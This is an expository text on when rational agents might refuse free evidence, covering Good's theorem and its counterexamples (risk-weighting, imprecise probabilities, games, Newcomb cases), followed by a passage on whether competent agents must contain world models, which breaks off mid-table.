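Buchak argues that the investor refuses because relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of misleading the person who gets it. There is a 0.12 probability that an unfavorable report keeps the investor out of a venture that would have succeeded, and a 0.08 probability that it saves her from one that would have failed. In expected utility theory, the potential benefit of evidence that changes an agent's choice always outweighs this risk, but for someone who prefers safe options it may not.

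Campbell-Moore and Salow report that Buchak also suggested in 2010 that refusing evidence might be instrumentally rational but epistemically irrational. The investor would do better financially by not reading the report, but she would fall short as an inquirer, so there would still be a sense in which she ought to read it.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that the suggestion fails. They assume that gathering evidence is epistemically rational if it promotes accurate credences, and they argue that if caution is a rational way to pursue goals in general, it should be a rational way to pursue accuracy. The Brier score does not suit a cautious agent, so they need a different measure of accuracy. Suppose the investor is 65 per cent sure of some claim and squares probabilities. By the Brier score, she would prefer a credence of 0.5, because it guarantees her a middling result. She would regard her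 own opinion as a poor guide to the truth, which seems incoherent. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore divide the squared distance by the larger of the credence and one minus the credence. With this penalty, she rates her own credence above every alternative.

In the paper's example, a piece of evidence is equally likely to raise her credence from 0.65 to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would expect the evidence to improve his Brier score slightly, from 0.2275 to 0.225. Using the new penalty, the cautious investor assigns a score of 0.455 to not looking and 0.470 to looking. Lower scores are better, so she should not look, even if she only wants an accurate opinion. The evidence might push her towards a falsehood, and she gives that possibility more weight than the possible gain.

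Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such examples exist for every risk-avoidant r that has a slope everywhere, and for every measure of accuracy that meets a few conditions. The evidence can be as weak as one likes, unlike the investor's report, because even a slight change in credence affects accuracy. The result assumes that caution belongs in the pursuit of truth, which someone could reject by holding that epistemic standards are the same for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. But they point out that the argument still works if one takes an ordinary average of the penalties, as long as the penalty is one by which a cautious agent rates her own credence best. They leave open whether to conclude that avoiding evidence can be epistemically rational or that risk-avoidance is irrational.

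### A coin and an unknown company

The investor has a single credence in each proposition, even though she weights it oddly. Some philosophers think that a rational agent with very little evidence should not have a single credence. If someone asks her how likely it is that a foreign company she has never heard of made a profit last year, any exact figure may seem arbitrary. On the theory of *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability functions represents her opinion. The functions might span every probability from 0 to 1 that the company made a profit, while all assigning 1/2 to a fair coin's landing heads. The set is like a committee whose members each have precise credences.

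Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, discuss the conflict between this theory and the idea that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence. The conflict comes from an effect called *dilation*. Suppose someone has tossed the coin out of the agent's sight. Let X be the claim that the company made a profit, and suppose X has nothing to do with the coin. A friend who knows both outcomes offers to tell her whether "heads if and only if X" is true. This statement is true if the coin landed heads and the company made a profit, or if neither happened.

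A committee member who gives X a probability of x gives the friend's statement a probability of 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, whatever x is. His probability of heads becomes 0.5x/0.5 = x if he learns that the statement is true, and 1 − x if he learns that it is false. The standard rule for updating a set of probabilities is to conditionalize each member separately. Since x takes every value from 0 to 1 across the committee, the agent's probability of heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. She knows in advance that this will happen whichever answer she gets.

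What she does next depends on her decision rule. The *gamma-maximin* rule is to choose the option whose minimum expected utility across the committee members is highest. Suppose she can bet on heads, to win 1.2 or lose 1. Before she hears the answer, every member values the bet at 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so she should take it. After either answer, the members' valuations run from −1 to 1.2. The minimum is now −1, so she declines the bet and gets 0. Hearing the answer therefore lowers the value of her best option from 0.1 to 0, and she would pay anything less than 0.1 not to hear it.

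Yet Good's theorem applies to each committee member, and none of them would pay to avoid the answer. The member who gives X a probability of 0.5 would bet on heads either way, so the answer is worth nothing to him. The member who gives X a probability of 0.8 would bet only if the answer was "true". Hearing the answer before deciding is worth 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 to him, compared with 0.1 for betting without it. The agent refuses information that no member of her committee objects to, because she judges the bet after each answer by whichever member likes it least. If the answer is "true", that is the member who is sure the company made a loss, and if "false", the member who is sure it made a profit.

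Bradley and Steele give a simpler example. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white. The agent doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white has an expected utility of 1. If the agent learns which urn the marble came from, her probability for black spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If she uses gamma-maximin, she will then decline the bet, so she would give up nearly 1 unit of expected utility to avoid learning which urn it was.

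### Permission to pay, but no obligation

Gamma-maximin is only one way to choose with imprecise probabilities. Bradley and Steele prefer the *non-dominated-set* rule (NDS), which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility according to every member of the committee. Before the friend answers, NDS requires the agent to bet, because every member values the bet at 0.1 and declining at 0. Afterwards, the members disagree about which option is better, so the agent may bet or decline.

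NDS permits her to pay a small amount to avoid the answer, because she cannot be sure that she will bet after hearing it, and if she doesn't, she will lose something that every member wants her to have. But Bradley and Steele think it matters much more whether a decision theory requires an agent to avoid free evidence or merely permits it, and they prove that NDS never requires it. Good's theorem suggests why. Each committee member thinks that hearing the answer and then following his own advice is at least as good as choosing now, and NDS allows the agent to follow his advice. So the members can never all agree that she must pay. According to Bradley and Steele, earlier work implies that no rule for imprecise agents can do better.

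The result answers the charge that imprecise probabilities force people to pay to avoid information, but it doesn't show that people who have them have a positive reason to look. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) tries to come closer to giving one. He accepts that Good's theorem fails for imprecise agents, but argues that they can still value evidence in the sense of deferring to the opinions they would hold if they had it. He offers two principles of deference for imprecise probabilities and shows that rational imprecise agents satisfy them. These principles concern whose opinion an agent should trust, so an agent who uses gamma-maximin could accept them and still do worse in her bets after listening to her friend.

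### Infinitely many possibilities

An agent who has a single probability function and maximises expected utility can also pay to avoid evidence if her credences violate countable additivity. Bayesian statisticians are sometimes tempted to violate it so that they can treat every whole number as equally likely. Countable additivity rules this out because the credences would have to add up to 1, but they add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each has the same positive value.

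One response is to require only *finite* additivity, so that an agent can give each number a credence of zero while giving a credence of 1 to its being some number or other. Suppose that one of two machines has printed a whole number, and the agent thinks each machine is equally likely to have printed it. Machine A prints 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on. She thinks machine B is equally likely to print any whole number, so she gives each number a probability of zero of being printed by B. Whatever number she sees, she will therefore become certain that it came from A.

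Someone offers her a bet that wins 1 if the machine was A and loses 10 if it was B. Given her present credences, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. But she knows she will accept it if she looks at the number, so she should pay up to 4.5 not to look. As in the stable example, anything she might see would raise her credence in A, in this case from 1/2 to 1, so Good's proof does not apply.

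Another response is to use an *improper prior*, which gives possibilities positive weights that add up to infinity. The weights are not probabilities, but the usual formula often turns them into probabilities once some evidence arrives. Suppose that two cards have consecutive whole numbers on them, and the agent draws one at random. She gives the pair 1 and 2 a weight of 2, the pair 2 and 3 a weight of 4, the pair 3 and 4 a weight of 8, and so on, doubling each time. If she sees a 7, the pair is either 6 and 7 or 7 and 8. The pair 7 and 8 has twice the weight, so she becomes 2/3 confident that she has the lower card. She would be at least as confident of this if she saw any other number.

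A bet that wins 1 if she has the lower card and loses 1.5 if she has the higher one will then look attractive to her, with an expected utility of 1/6. But she drew at random, so she had an even chance of drawing either card. If she looks, she will accept a bet that loses 0.25 on average, whatever the pair.

In their 2008 paper *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined both kinds of prior, along with imprecise probabilities. They concluded that the only theory that never permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence is expected utility theory with a single probability function that is countably additive and proper, meaning that its total is 1.

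The problem with infinite cases matters less in practice, because any real machine has a largest number it can print. If machine B is equally likely to print any number up to a million, a number of 20 or more is evidence for B. Good's theorem then applies again. A statistician who uses an improper prior as a convenient approximation can check whether a proper prior would give much the same answer. These remedies don't help the investor, because her case is already finite, with only two reports and two outcomes.

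### Refusing evidence as an argument for expected utility

Results like these suggest an argument for expected utility theory. If a rational agent would never pay to avoid free evidence, and only that theory guarantees that she won't, she should follow it. Wakker counted aversion to information against rival theories. In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a similar case against theories that treat avoiding bets with unknown odds as rational. They suggested that people who avoid such bets are misapplying a suspicion that is sensible in ordinary life, where the person offering the bet often knows more about the odds.

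The argument cannot take its first premise from Good's theorem, because Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, which is what the argument is meant to establish. Bradley and Steele instead find some support for the premise in common sense, since a sensible person who thought free evidence unhelpful would ignore it rather than pay to avoid it.

Suppose the investor pays 0.03 to avoid the analyst's report and then invests. If she had read the report and invested regardless, she would have been 0.03 better off whether or not the venture succeeded. The same goes for the agent who pays to avoid her friend's answer and then bets on heads. Each ends up worse off in every possible state than if she had taken another course that was apparently open to her.

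Defenders of sophisticated choice reply that reading the report and investing regardless is not one of the investor's options, because she knows that she would stay out after a bad report. She could make it an option by being resolute, but after a bad report she would then have to invest in a venture that she scored at −0.28.

Bradley and Steele also plan by sophisticated choice, but they accept that a decision theory should not require people to pay to avoid free evidence, and conclude that an imprecise agent should use NDS. Buchak keeps a theory that sometimes does require it. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she replies to Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, two philosophers who hold that only expected-utility maximizers are rational. She reports Briggs's complaint that a risk-weighted agent loses a valuable tool for simplifying decisions, and argues that neither critic succeeds.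 The investor does lose some convenience, because she can't set aside the outcomes that her options share, as the Allais lotteries show, or evaluate each branch of a plan separately and then combine the results.

Expected-utility maximizers may also have to pay to avoid free evidence if they doubt that they will conditionalize, as Neth showed. Such payments can be rational, since the bettor who knows that she muddles horses is reasonable to protect herself. A critic of Buchak can answer that the bettor is paying to prevent a mistake, while the investor expects to make none. The investor pays to prevent a choice that she will think correct when she makes it, and that follows from the same attitude to risk she has now. To Buchak's critics this looks like a conflict within her own standards. On Buchak's theory her standards stay the same, but they apply to whole gambles, and reading the report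 would change which gamble she faced.

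## Predictors and opponents: when being informed changes the outcome

People often change what they do when they know that someone is better informed, whereas a horse runs the same whether or not a bettor has heard the weather forecast. Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2004) presents a game in which a player does worse by learning the facts, even though the information is free and accurate and she responds to it correctly.

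The players are Dan, who chooses T or B, and Clara, who chooses L, M or R. Neither sees the other's choice. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives the payoffs below, with Dan's first and Clara's second, where 0 < ε ≤ 1/2.

| State and Dan's choice | Clara plays L | Clara plays M | Clara plays R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1, T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
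| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Let ε be 0.1, and suppose first that neither player knows the state. L gives Clara 2 if Dan plays B and 0.2 if he plays T. M and R each give her something in only one of the two states, so each averages 1.5 if Dan plays B and 0.15 if he plays T. Clara therefore does best with L whatever Dan does. Dan can work this out, so he plays B, and both get 2.

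Now suppose Clara learns the state, and Dan knows she has learned it but doesn't know it himself. In state 1, R is her best choice whatever he does, because it gives her 3 instead of 2 if he plays B, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if he plays T. In state 2, M is best for the same reason. Dan realises that she will never play L, so B would give him nothing. He plays T and gets 1, and Clara gets 0.3. Learning the state has lowered her payoff by 1.7, and Dan is worse off too.

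The loss arises when Dan switches from B to T. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu considers what happens if Clara learns the state but Dan still thinks she is ignorant. He plays B, and she gets 3. Knowing the state is therefore worth 1 to her if she can keep her knowledge secret, but she should refuse to learn it if Dan will find out. The imprecise agents of the last case, who judge each option by its lowest expected utility, may refuse even secret information. Liu gives a game in which such a player would do so because the information dilates her probabilities.

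A bettor can ignore an unwelcome forecast. Clara could promise to ignore what she learns and play L, but Dan has no reason to believe her, because if he did and played B, she could get 3 by breaking the promise. She would do better to let him watch her burn the message unopened.

### Rivals and used cars

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes the same difficulty for a firm that sees its rival's output before choosing its own. Suppose that two firms have no costs, and that the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each makes a profit of 16. If one firm moves first and knows that the other will see its output, it produces 6. The second firm's best reply is 3, so the price falls to 3 and the second firm makes 9. The paper explains that the second firm cannot credibly ignore what it has seen.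 It would like to threaten to produce 4 regardless, but once its rival has produced 6, carrying out the threat would reduce its profit from 9 to 8.

Wheeler also discusses George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Suppose, using invented prices, that half the cars on a lot are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a customer and $8,000 to the dealer, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to the customer and $3,500 to the dealer. If nobody can tell them apart, a car is worth $7,000 on average to the customer and $5,750 to the dealer, so they can trade at $6,500. If the dealer can tell them apart and the customer knows he can, she will suspect that any car he offers at $6,500 is bad. He won't sell a good car for less than $8,000, and she won't pay that much for a car that might be bad. The good cars go unsold, and the dealer earns less than he would if he knew nothing about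 cars.

Dealers usually solve this by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which gives customers some of the missing information. Wheeler points out that making the dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work.

### The Hirshleifer effect

News can also cause harm when everyone hears it at once. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Jack Hirshleifer, who analysed it in 1971. Insurance is the simplest example.

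Suppose two farmers have fields on opposite banks of a river. The river will flood one of the fields, and each is equally likely to be flooded. The dry field will produce a crop worth 200, and the flooded one will produce nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of their earnings, so a farmer without insurance has an expected utility of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07. If they agree beforehand to split the surviving crop equally, each is certain to get 100, which has a utility of 10.

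Before the two farmers sign their agreement to share, a forecaster offers to announce which field will flood. If she does, the farmer with the dry field will no longer want to share. Neither farmer can then insure against the flood, so their expected utility, calculated before the announcement, falls from 10 to 7.07. They should ask her to wait until they have signed, when the announcement will do no harm.

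A warning before they signed could still be worth having if it let the unlucky farmer harvest some of the crop before the flood. Saving at least 34 of the 200 would make up for the lost insurance. But the farmers would do better still to sign first, hear the warning and then share everything they had saved.

This case violates the assumption that every act open to an agent now will still be open after she learns. Sharing needs the other farmer's consent, and he will give it only while he thinks he might need the money himself. If only one farmer heard the forecast and her neighbour did not suspect it, she could sign when her own field was going to flood and refuse when it wasn't, which would give her an expected utility of about 12.07. If he knew she had heard it, he would infer from her willingness to sign that her field was going to flood, and would refuse.

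### Spoiling the novel

An agent can also lose by learning when nobody else is involved. In Crime Novel, one of Schwarz's counterexamples, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel because she enjoys the suspense. If she first read a plot summary that names the villain, she would prefer the biography. If the novel is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 4 spoiled, and the biography is worth 7, reading the summary lowers the value of her best choice from 10 to 7.

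Here the payoffs depend on what the agent knows. If the butler did it, the novel is worth 10 to someone who doesn't know that and 4 to someone who does. Good's proof assumes the payoff is the same for both.

Schwarz adds that her evidence does not form a partition. By reading the summary, she learns that the butler did it and that she knows he did. Only the second fact spoils her enjoyment. Every possible result of reading the summary includes her knowing who the villain is, so the results don't cover the possibility that she doesn't know. Schwarz thinks this is true of any realistic case, since people who learn something usually notice that they have. In most cases this extra knowledge doesn't affect the payoffs, so we can safely ignore it when applying the theorem.

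### Looking inside Newcomb's box

In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one performs it, including those the act indicates but doesn't cause. *Causal decision theory* counts only the outcomes the act is likely to cause. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, an evidential theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. A causal theorist takes both, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way the second box adds $1,000.

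If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an evidential theorist calculates the expected value of taking only the opaque box as 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 by the same reasoning.

Now suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor took this offer into account. Schwarz calls this case Newcomb Revelation, and Skyrms uses a version of it. Once the evidential theorist knows what is in the opaque box, she will take both boxes, since that brings her $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. Looking is therefore a sign that she will take both, and so that the opaque box is empty. By her standards looking is worth $11,000 and declining is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. A causal theorist will take both boxes anyway, so he neither gains nor loses by looking.

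Skyrms credits Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz with showing in 1980 that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory. Schwarz explains where the proof goes wrong in this case. Someone who expects to decline the offer and take one box is nearly certain that the box is full. Good's formula weights each thing she might see by her present credence in it, so the calculated value of looking is about $991,000, slightly more than the value of declining. But if she does look, the box is probably empty, and the formula misses this because it assumes that whether she looks has no bearing on what she will find.

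### Checking for rain

Causal decision theorists may also have to refuse free evidence. In Schwarz's example Rain, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look outside to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes based on whether she expected the agent to look.

| What the predictor expected | Black box | White box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent will look | $1 | $0 |
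| The agent won't look | $0 | $2 |

The agent thinks each prediction is equally likely. If she doesn't look through the window, she will take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor predicted she would look, and will take the black box. By her current credences, the black box has only an even chance of containing its dollar, so looking has an expected payoff of only $0.50, and she should not look.

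If she looked, her credence that the predictor expected her to look would rise from 1/2 to nearly 1, whatever the weather. As at the stable, her possible later credences don't average to her present one. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so looking can't causally affect the state, but it is still evidence about the state.

In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) calls an act *symptomatic* if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. He shows that causal decision theory may recommend against free observations, and even against its own use in later choices. In Rain, the causal theorist would like to look and then take the white box, but she knows that after looking she will prefer the black one. Maher also shows that causal decision theory never recommends against a free observation if the agent can control her future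 choices. If the causal theorist could commit to the white box, looking would be harmless, but it would also be useless because she would ignore what she learned.

Some causal theorists also require an act to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it must still look best to an agent who supposes she is about to perform it. Both options in Rain are ratifiable, so this requirement allows the agent to look. If she is going to look, she should expect the black box to hold $1 and the white box to be empty, so she has no reason to regret looking. If she isn't going to look, she should expect the white box to hold $2, so she has no reason to regret that either. But on one version, which Skyrms attributes to William Harper, she must choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility by her original credences, so she would still refuse to look.

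### Evidence about one's own choice

In another of Schwarz's cases, Middle Knowledge, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. The agent can read a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the right box. A causal theorist who reads the note will follow it and expect $0.90. If she chooses without reading it, she can expect the full dollar, because the psychologist has put the money in the box she would take without evidence.

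Suppose she has no idea which box that is. Each box then has an expected payoff of $0.50, so Good's proof would value choosing without the note at $0.50 too. But choosing without the note is worth about $1, because whichever box she takes is likely to be the right one. Relying on the note would make her slightly less likely to pick the right box than following her own unprompted inclination.

An agent's inclination can also make it harder for her to choose. Skyrms imagines a demon who has predicted which of two boxes she will take and put money in the other. The demon put $1,000 in box A if it predicted she would take B, and $1,100 in B if it predicted she would take A. Leaning towards B is therefore evidence that the money is in A, but if she then leans towards A, that is evidence that it is in B. She can't safely toss a coin to decide, because the demon will boil her in oil if she randomises.

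If she keeps taking account of this free evidence about herself, she may never make up her mind. Good's theorem does not imply that she should keep going, because it doesn't cover a policy that may never reach a choice. If there is any chance of getting stuck, she may do better to pick a box at once.

### Skyrms's repair

Skyrms accepts that evidential theorists cannot rely on Good's theorem, but argues that causal theorists can. He describes the world in terms of states that the agent's act cannot influence, each of which determines the chance of every consequence of every act. He then requires that, given the act and the state, what the agent learns changes neither how good a consequence is nor its chance. The first condition is his precise version of the assumption that the information is free. He thinks the second holds whenever the states are specified properly.

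Rain appears to meet both conditions. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, their contents are the same whether or not the agent looks at the weather, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Yet she should refuse to look. Schwarz finds Skyrms's argument hand-wavy and thinks his own counterexamples suggest that it is fallacious.

The repair seems useful but incomplete. Skyrms's proof assumes that only the result of an observation, not the act of looking, changes the agent's credences in the states. In Rain, the act of looking changes them too. A third condition, that her decision to look is no evidence about the state, would exclude the case. The bettor at the races meets all three conditions, since her decision to turn on the radio is no evidence about which horse will win.

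### Is the evidence really free?

Many Bayesians would say that none of these cases threatens Good's theorem, which applies only to free evidence. According to Wheeler, they hold that the evidence in apparent exceptions always has a hidden cost.

This is plainly right about Crime Novel, where reading the summary spoils the agent's enjoyment of the book. A reader of Schwarz's post suggests instead that reading a novel unspoiled and reading it spoiled are different acts. On that description, the summary makes one of those acts unavailable to her, so it isn't free either.

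The same reply applies to the games. Clara's payoff depends on Dan's choice, and Dan chooses differently because she has looked. Good's assumptions rule this out. If Dan would play B regardless, her information would be free and worth 1 to her, as in Liu's version. Likewise, the farmers lose their insurance because of the forecast.

A hidden cost is harder to find in Rain or Newcomb Revelation, because looking doesn't move money between boxes or make any sum less valuable. One can still exclude these cases by requiring that looking not be *evidence* about anything that affects the payoffs. But this is a new restriction on the theorem, and it goes beyond what people ordinarily mean by "free".

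The theorem would be empty if "free" meant only that the agent does not expect to be worse off for having the evidence, because that definition would rule out every counterexample. The conditions must instead be ones she can check before she works out whether looking is worthwhile. She can ask whether anyone will respond to her looking, whether knowing the answer will change how much she values any outcome, and whether her decision to look is a sign of anything that matters. If the answer to all three is no, and Good's other assumptions hold, the theorem applies and she should look.

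These conditions usually hold when someone reads a thermometer or checks a tyre. They often fail in bargaining, insurance and competition between firms, where other people watch what an agent finds out and respond to it. Osborne notes that information can hurt a player in a game, but he thinks it cannot hurt an agent in a single-person decision. Wheeler objects that it can hurt a lone agent with imprecise probabilities. Rain is another counterexample. It is a single-person decision, because the predictor has finished acting before the agent decides whether to look and will not respond to anything she does, yet information can still hurt her.

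How much an agent can lose by being informed depends on what others can take away in response. Suppose the bookmaker sees the bettor listening to the weather report and raises the amount she loses on a losing bet from $2 to $3. Backing the favourite is then worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the report is worth nothing to her. It doesn't harm her either, because she can still decline to bet, as she would have done without it. But suppose he had been offering bets that won $2 or lost $1. She could then have backed either horse without the report, for an expected gain of $0.50. If the bookmaker refused to deal with anyone who had heard the forecast, hearing it would cost her that $0.50, so she should avoid it until she has placed her bet.

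## From thermostat to general agent: must competent behaviour contain a model?

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) puts it at the simple end of a scale of agency, with a chess engine that plans many moves ahead much further along. The chess engine has to predict what its moves will lead to, but it is less clear that the thermostat predicts anything. Because the thermostat still does its job, it is a hard case for the claim that a competent agent must contain a model of its world (the containment claim).

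### Conant and Ashby's regulator

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. A regulator is anything that holds some quantity steady. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain that Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean something that behaves like a coarser version of the system.

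Suppose the weather is equally likely to be mild or cold, and a controller that can sense the weather sets a heater to low or high. The table gives the resulting temperature in two rooms.

| Weather | Draughty room, low heat | Draughty room, high heat | Insulated room, low heat | Insulated room, high heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 20° | 24° | 20° | 23° |
| Cold | 16° | 20° | 20° | 23° |

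Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator is the one that makes the temperature most predictable. In the draughty room, the best regulator sets the heat low in mild weather and high in cold weather. The room then stays at 20° and the entropy is zero. Any other fixed policy leaves two equally likely temperatures, an entropy of one bit. Someone watching the best regulator could tell from the heater's dial alone whether it was cold outside.

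The proof shows that a regulator of this kind chooses its response as a deterministic function of the system's state. There are exceptions, because the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo and colleagues note. For example, if the heater had two low settings that gave the same heat, a controller could switch between them at random and regulate just as well.

The insulated room is a bigger difficulty, because a controller stuck on low regulates it perfectly, keeping it at 20° in either weather. "Low, whatever the weather" is a fixed function of the weather, so it counts as a model by Conant and Ashby's standard, even though you can't tell the weather from the dial. *General agents contain world models* dismisses the theorem for this reason. The entropy standard is also odd, since a controller stuck on high would hold the room at 23° and score equally well,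 as would one that held it at 45°.

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) repeats the complaint that the earlier paper's proof does not establish the claim in its title. He points to a more rigorous result from control theory, the *internal model principle*: a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

For example, suppose it is 0° outside and holding a room at T degrees takes T/10 kilowatts. A simple controller supplies one kilowatt for every degree that the room is below 20°. The room settles at about 18.2°, where the 1.8° shortfall produces the 1.8 kilowatts required to hold that temperature. An engineer can fix this by adding a component that accumulates the shortfall over time. Its output grows until the room reaches 20°, and then stays at two kilowatts. The controller now contains a component that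 can generate a constant output, which matches the disturbance, a constant loss of heat. To cancel a loss that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period. The classical principle applies only to linear systems, and Ruffini notes that no equally general version is available for non-linear ones.

On Ruffini's definition, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator allows a shorter program to describe the world, so the model need not be a copy. Suppose the world's output is 100 bits simpler with the regulator on than with it off. Ruffini proves that the world and the regulator then share 90 bits of information or fewer with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, times a fixed constant. The proof assumes that shorter programs are more probable to begin with.

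### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what "has" means. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

Suppose a room warms by 1° a minute while its heater is on and cools by 1° a minute while the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater off if it reads 24° or more and on if it reads 20° or less. Otherwise it leaves the heater as it is. Its task is to keep the room between 19° and 25°.

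If the heater is on and the room is between 20° and 23°, or the heater is off and the room is between 21° and 24°, then one of these two descriptions will also be true a minute later, and every minute after that. An observer can therefore say that when the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is between 20° and 23°, and when the heater is off, it "believes" the room is between 21° and 24°.

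These beliefs also change sensibly. Suppose the heater is on, and after a minute the thermostat reads 22°. A person who had started with the thermostat's belief would expect the room to be between 21° and 24° after a minute's heating, and would conclude from the reading that it is 22°. The heater stays on, so the observer attributes to the thermostat only the belief that the room is between 20° and 23°. The thermostat has lost information, which Virgo and colleagues allow, but its belief still includes the true temperature. If it instead reads 24°, it switches the heater off, and its new belief again includes the true temperature.

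Virgo and colleagues prove the result for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. From some starting point, an agent can keep its environment or itself within acceptable limits if and only if an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it. The beliefs must update in line with how the environment works, and they must always imply that the agent's goal is satisfied.

The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows the beliefs to be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, that the door is in some position from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. They disagree with Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers might as well begin by building a model, because a doorstop can be designed without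 one.

The observer also has to choose what to count as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. Someone who decided that the thermostat's purpose was to stop the heater from running for more than five minutes might attribute different beliefs to it. On this reading, the containment claim is true of thermostats, but we learn little from it about what is inside them. A stronger conclusion requires a more capable agent.

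### A robot and a sticking door

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. *General agents contain world models* argues the opposite for agents that can pursue many different goals.

The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether it is rational.

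A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal specifies a state the agent must reach or an action it must take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine, which takes a series of steps in the right order, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

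The *failure rate* δ limits the agent's regret, which is how far its performance falls short of the best achievable. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

Now suppose a household robot is in a hall with a sticking door that leads to the kitchen. Each time it pushes the door, it gets through with probability P. An experimenter who does not know P wants to find it out from the robot's choices alone. She offers the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

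- beep, then push the door on five separate occasions and get through at most k times
- flash a light, then push the door on five separate occasions and get through more than k times

The robot's first action commits it to one of these, and a good robot will pick the more likely one. The table gives the probabilities if P is 0.7.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
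| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | flash |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.969 | flash |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.837 | flash |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.528 | flash |
| 4 | 0.832 | 0.168 | beep |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | beep |

The experimenter tries each value of k and finds that the robot switches from flashing to beeping at 4. An optimal robot switches at the median number of successes, so P must be between about 0.69 and 0.87. The paper's procedure estimates P by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5 = 0.7. With 50 attempts instead of five, the robot would switch at 35, narrowing the range for P to between about 0.69 and 0.71. By asking similar questions about every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can reconstruct all the transition probabilities, which together make up a world model.

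An imperfect robot yields a less precise estimate of P. If δ is 0.2, the robot may beep at k = 3, because 0.472 is more than 80 per cent of 0.528. The procedure would then estimate P at 2.5/5 = 0.5.

### How accurate the model must be

The theorem limits the error in each estimated probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with five attempts at the door has depth 11, because the initial signal counts as one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, the push and the required result. If P is 0.5 and the robot is optimal (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5/10), or about 0.22. With 50 attempts, the depth is 101 and the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07.

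| Depth of goals | Attempts | Maximum error, δ = 0 | Maximum error, δ = 0.5 | Maximum error, δ = 0.9 |
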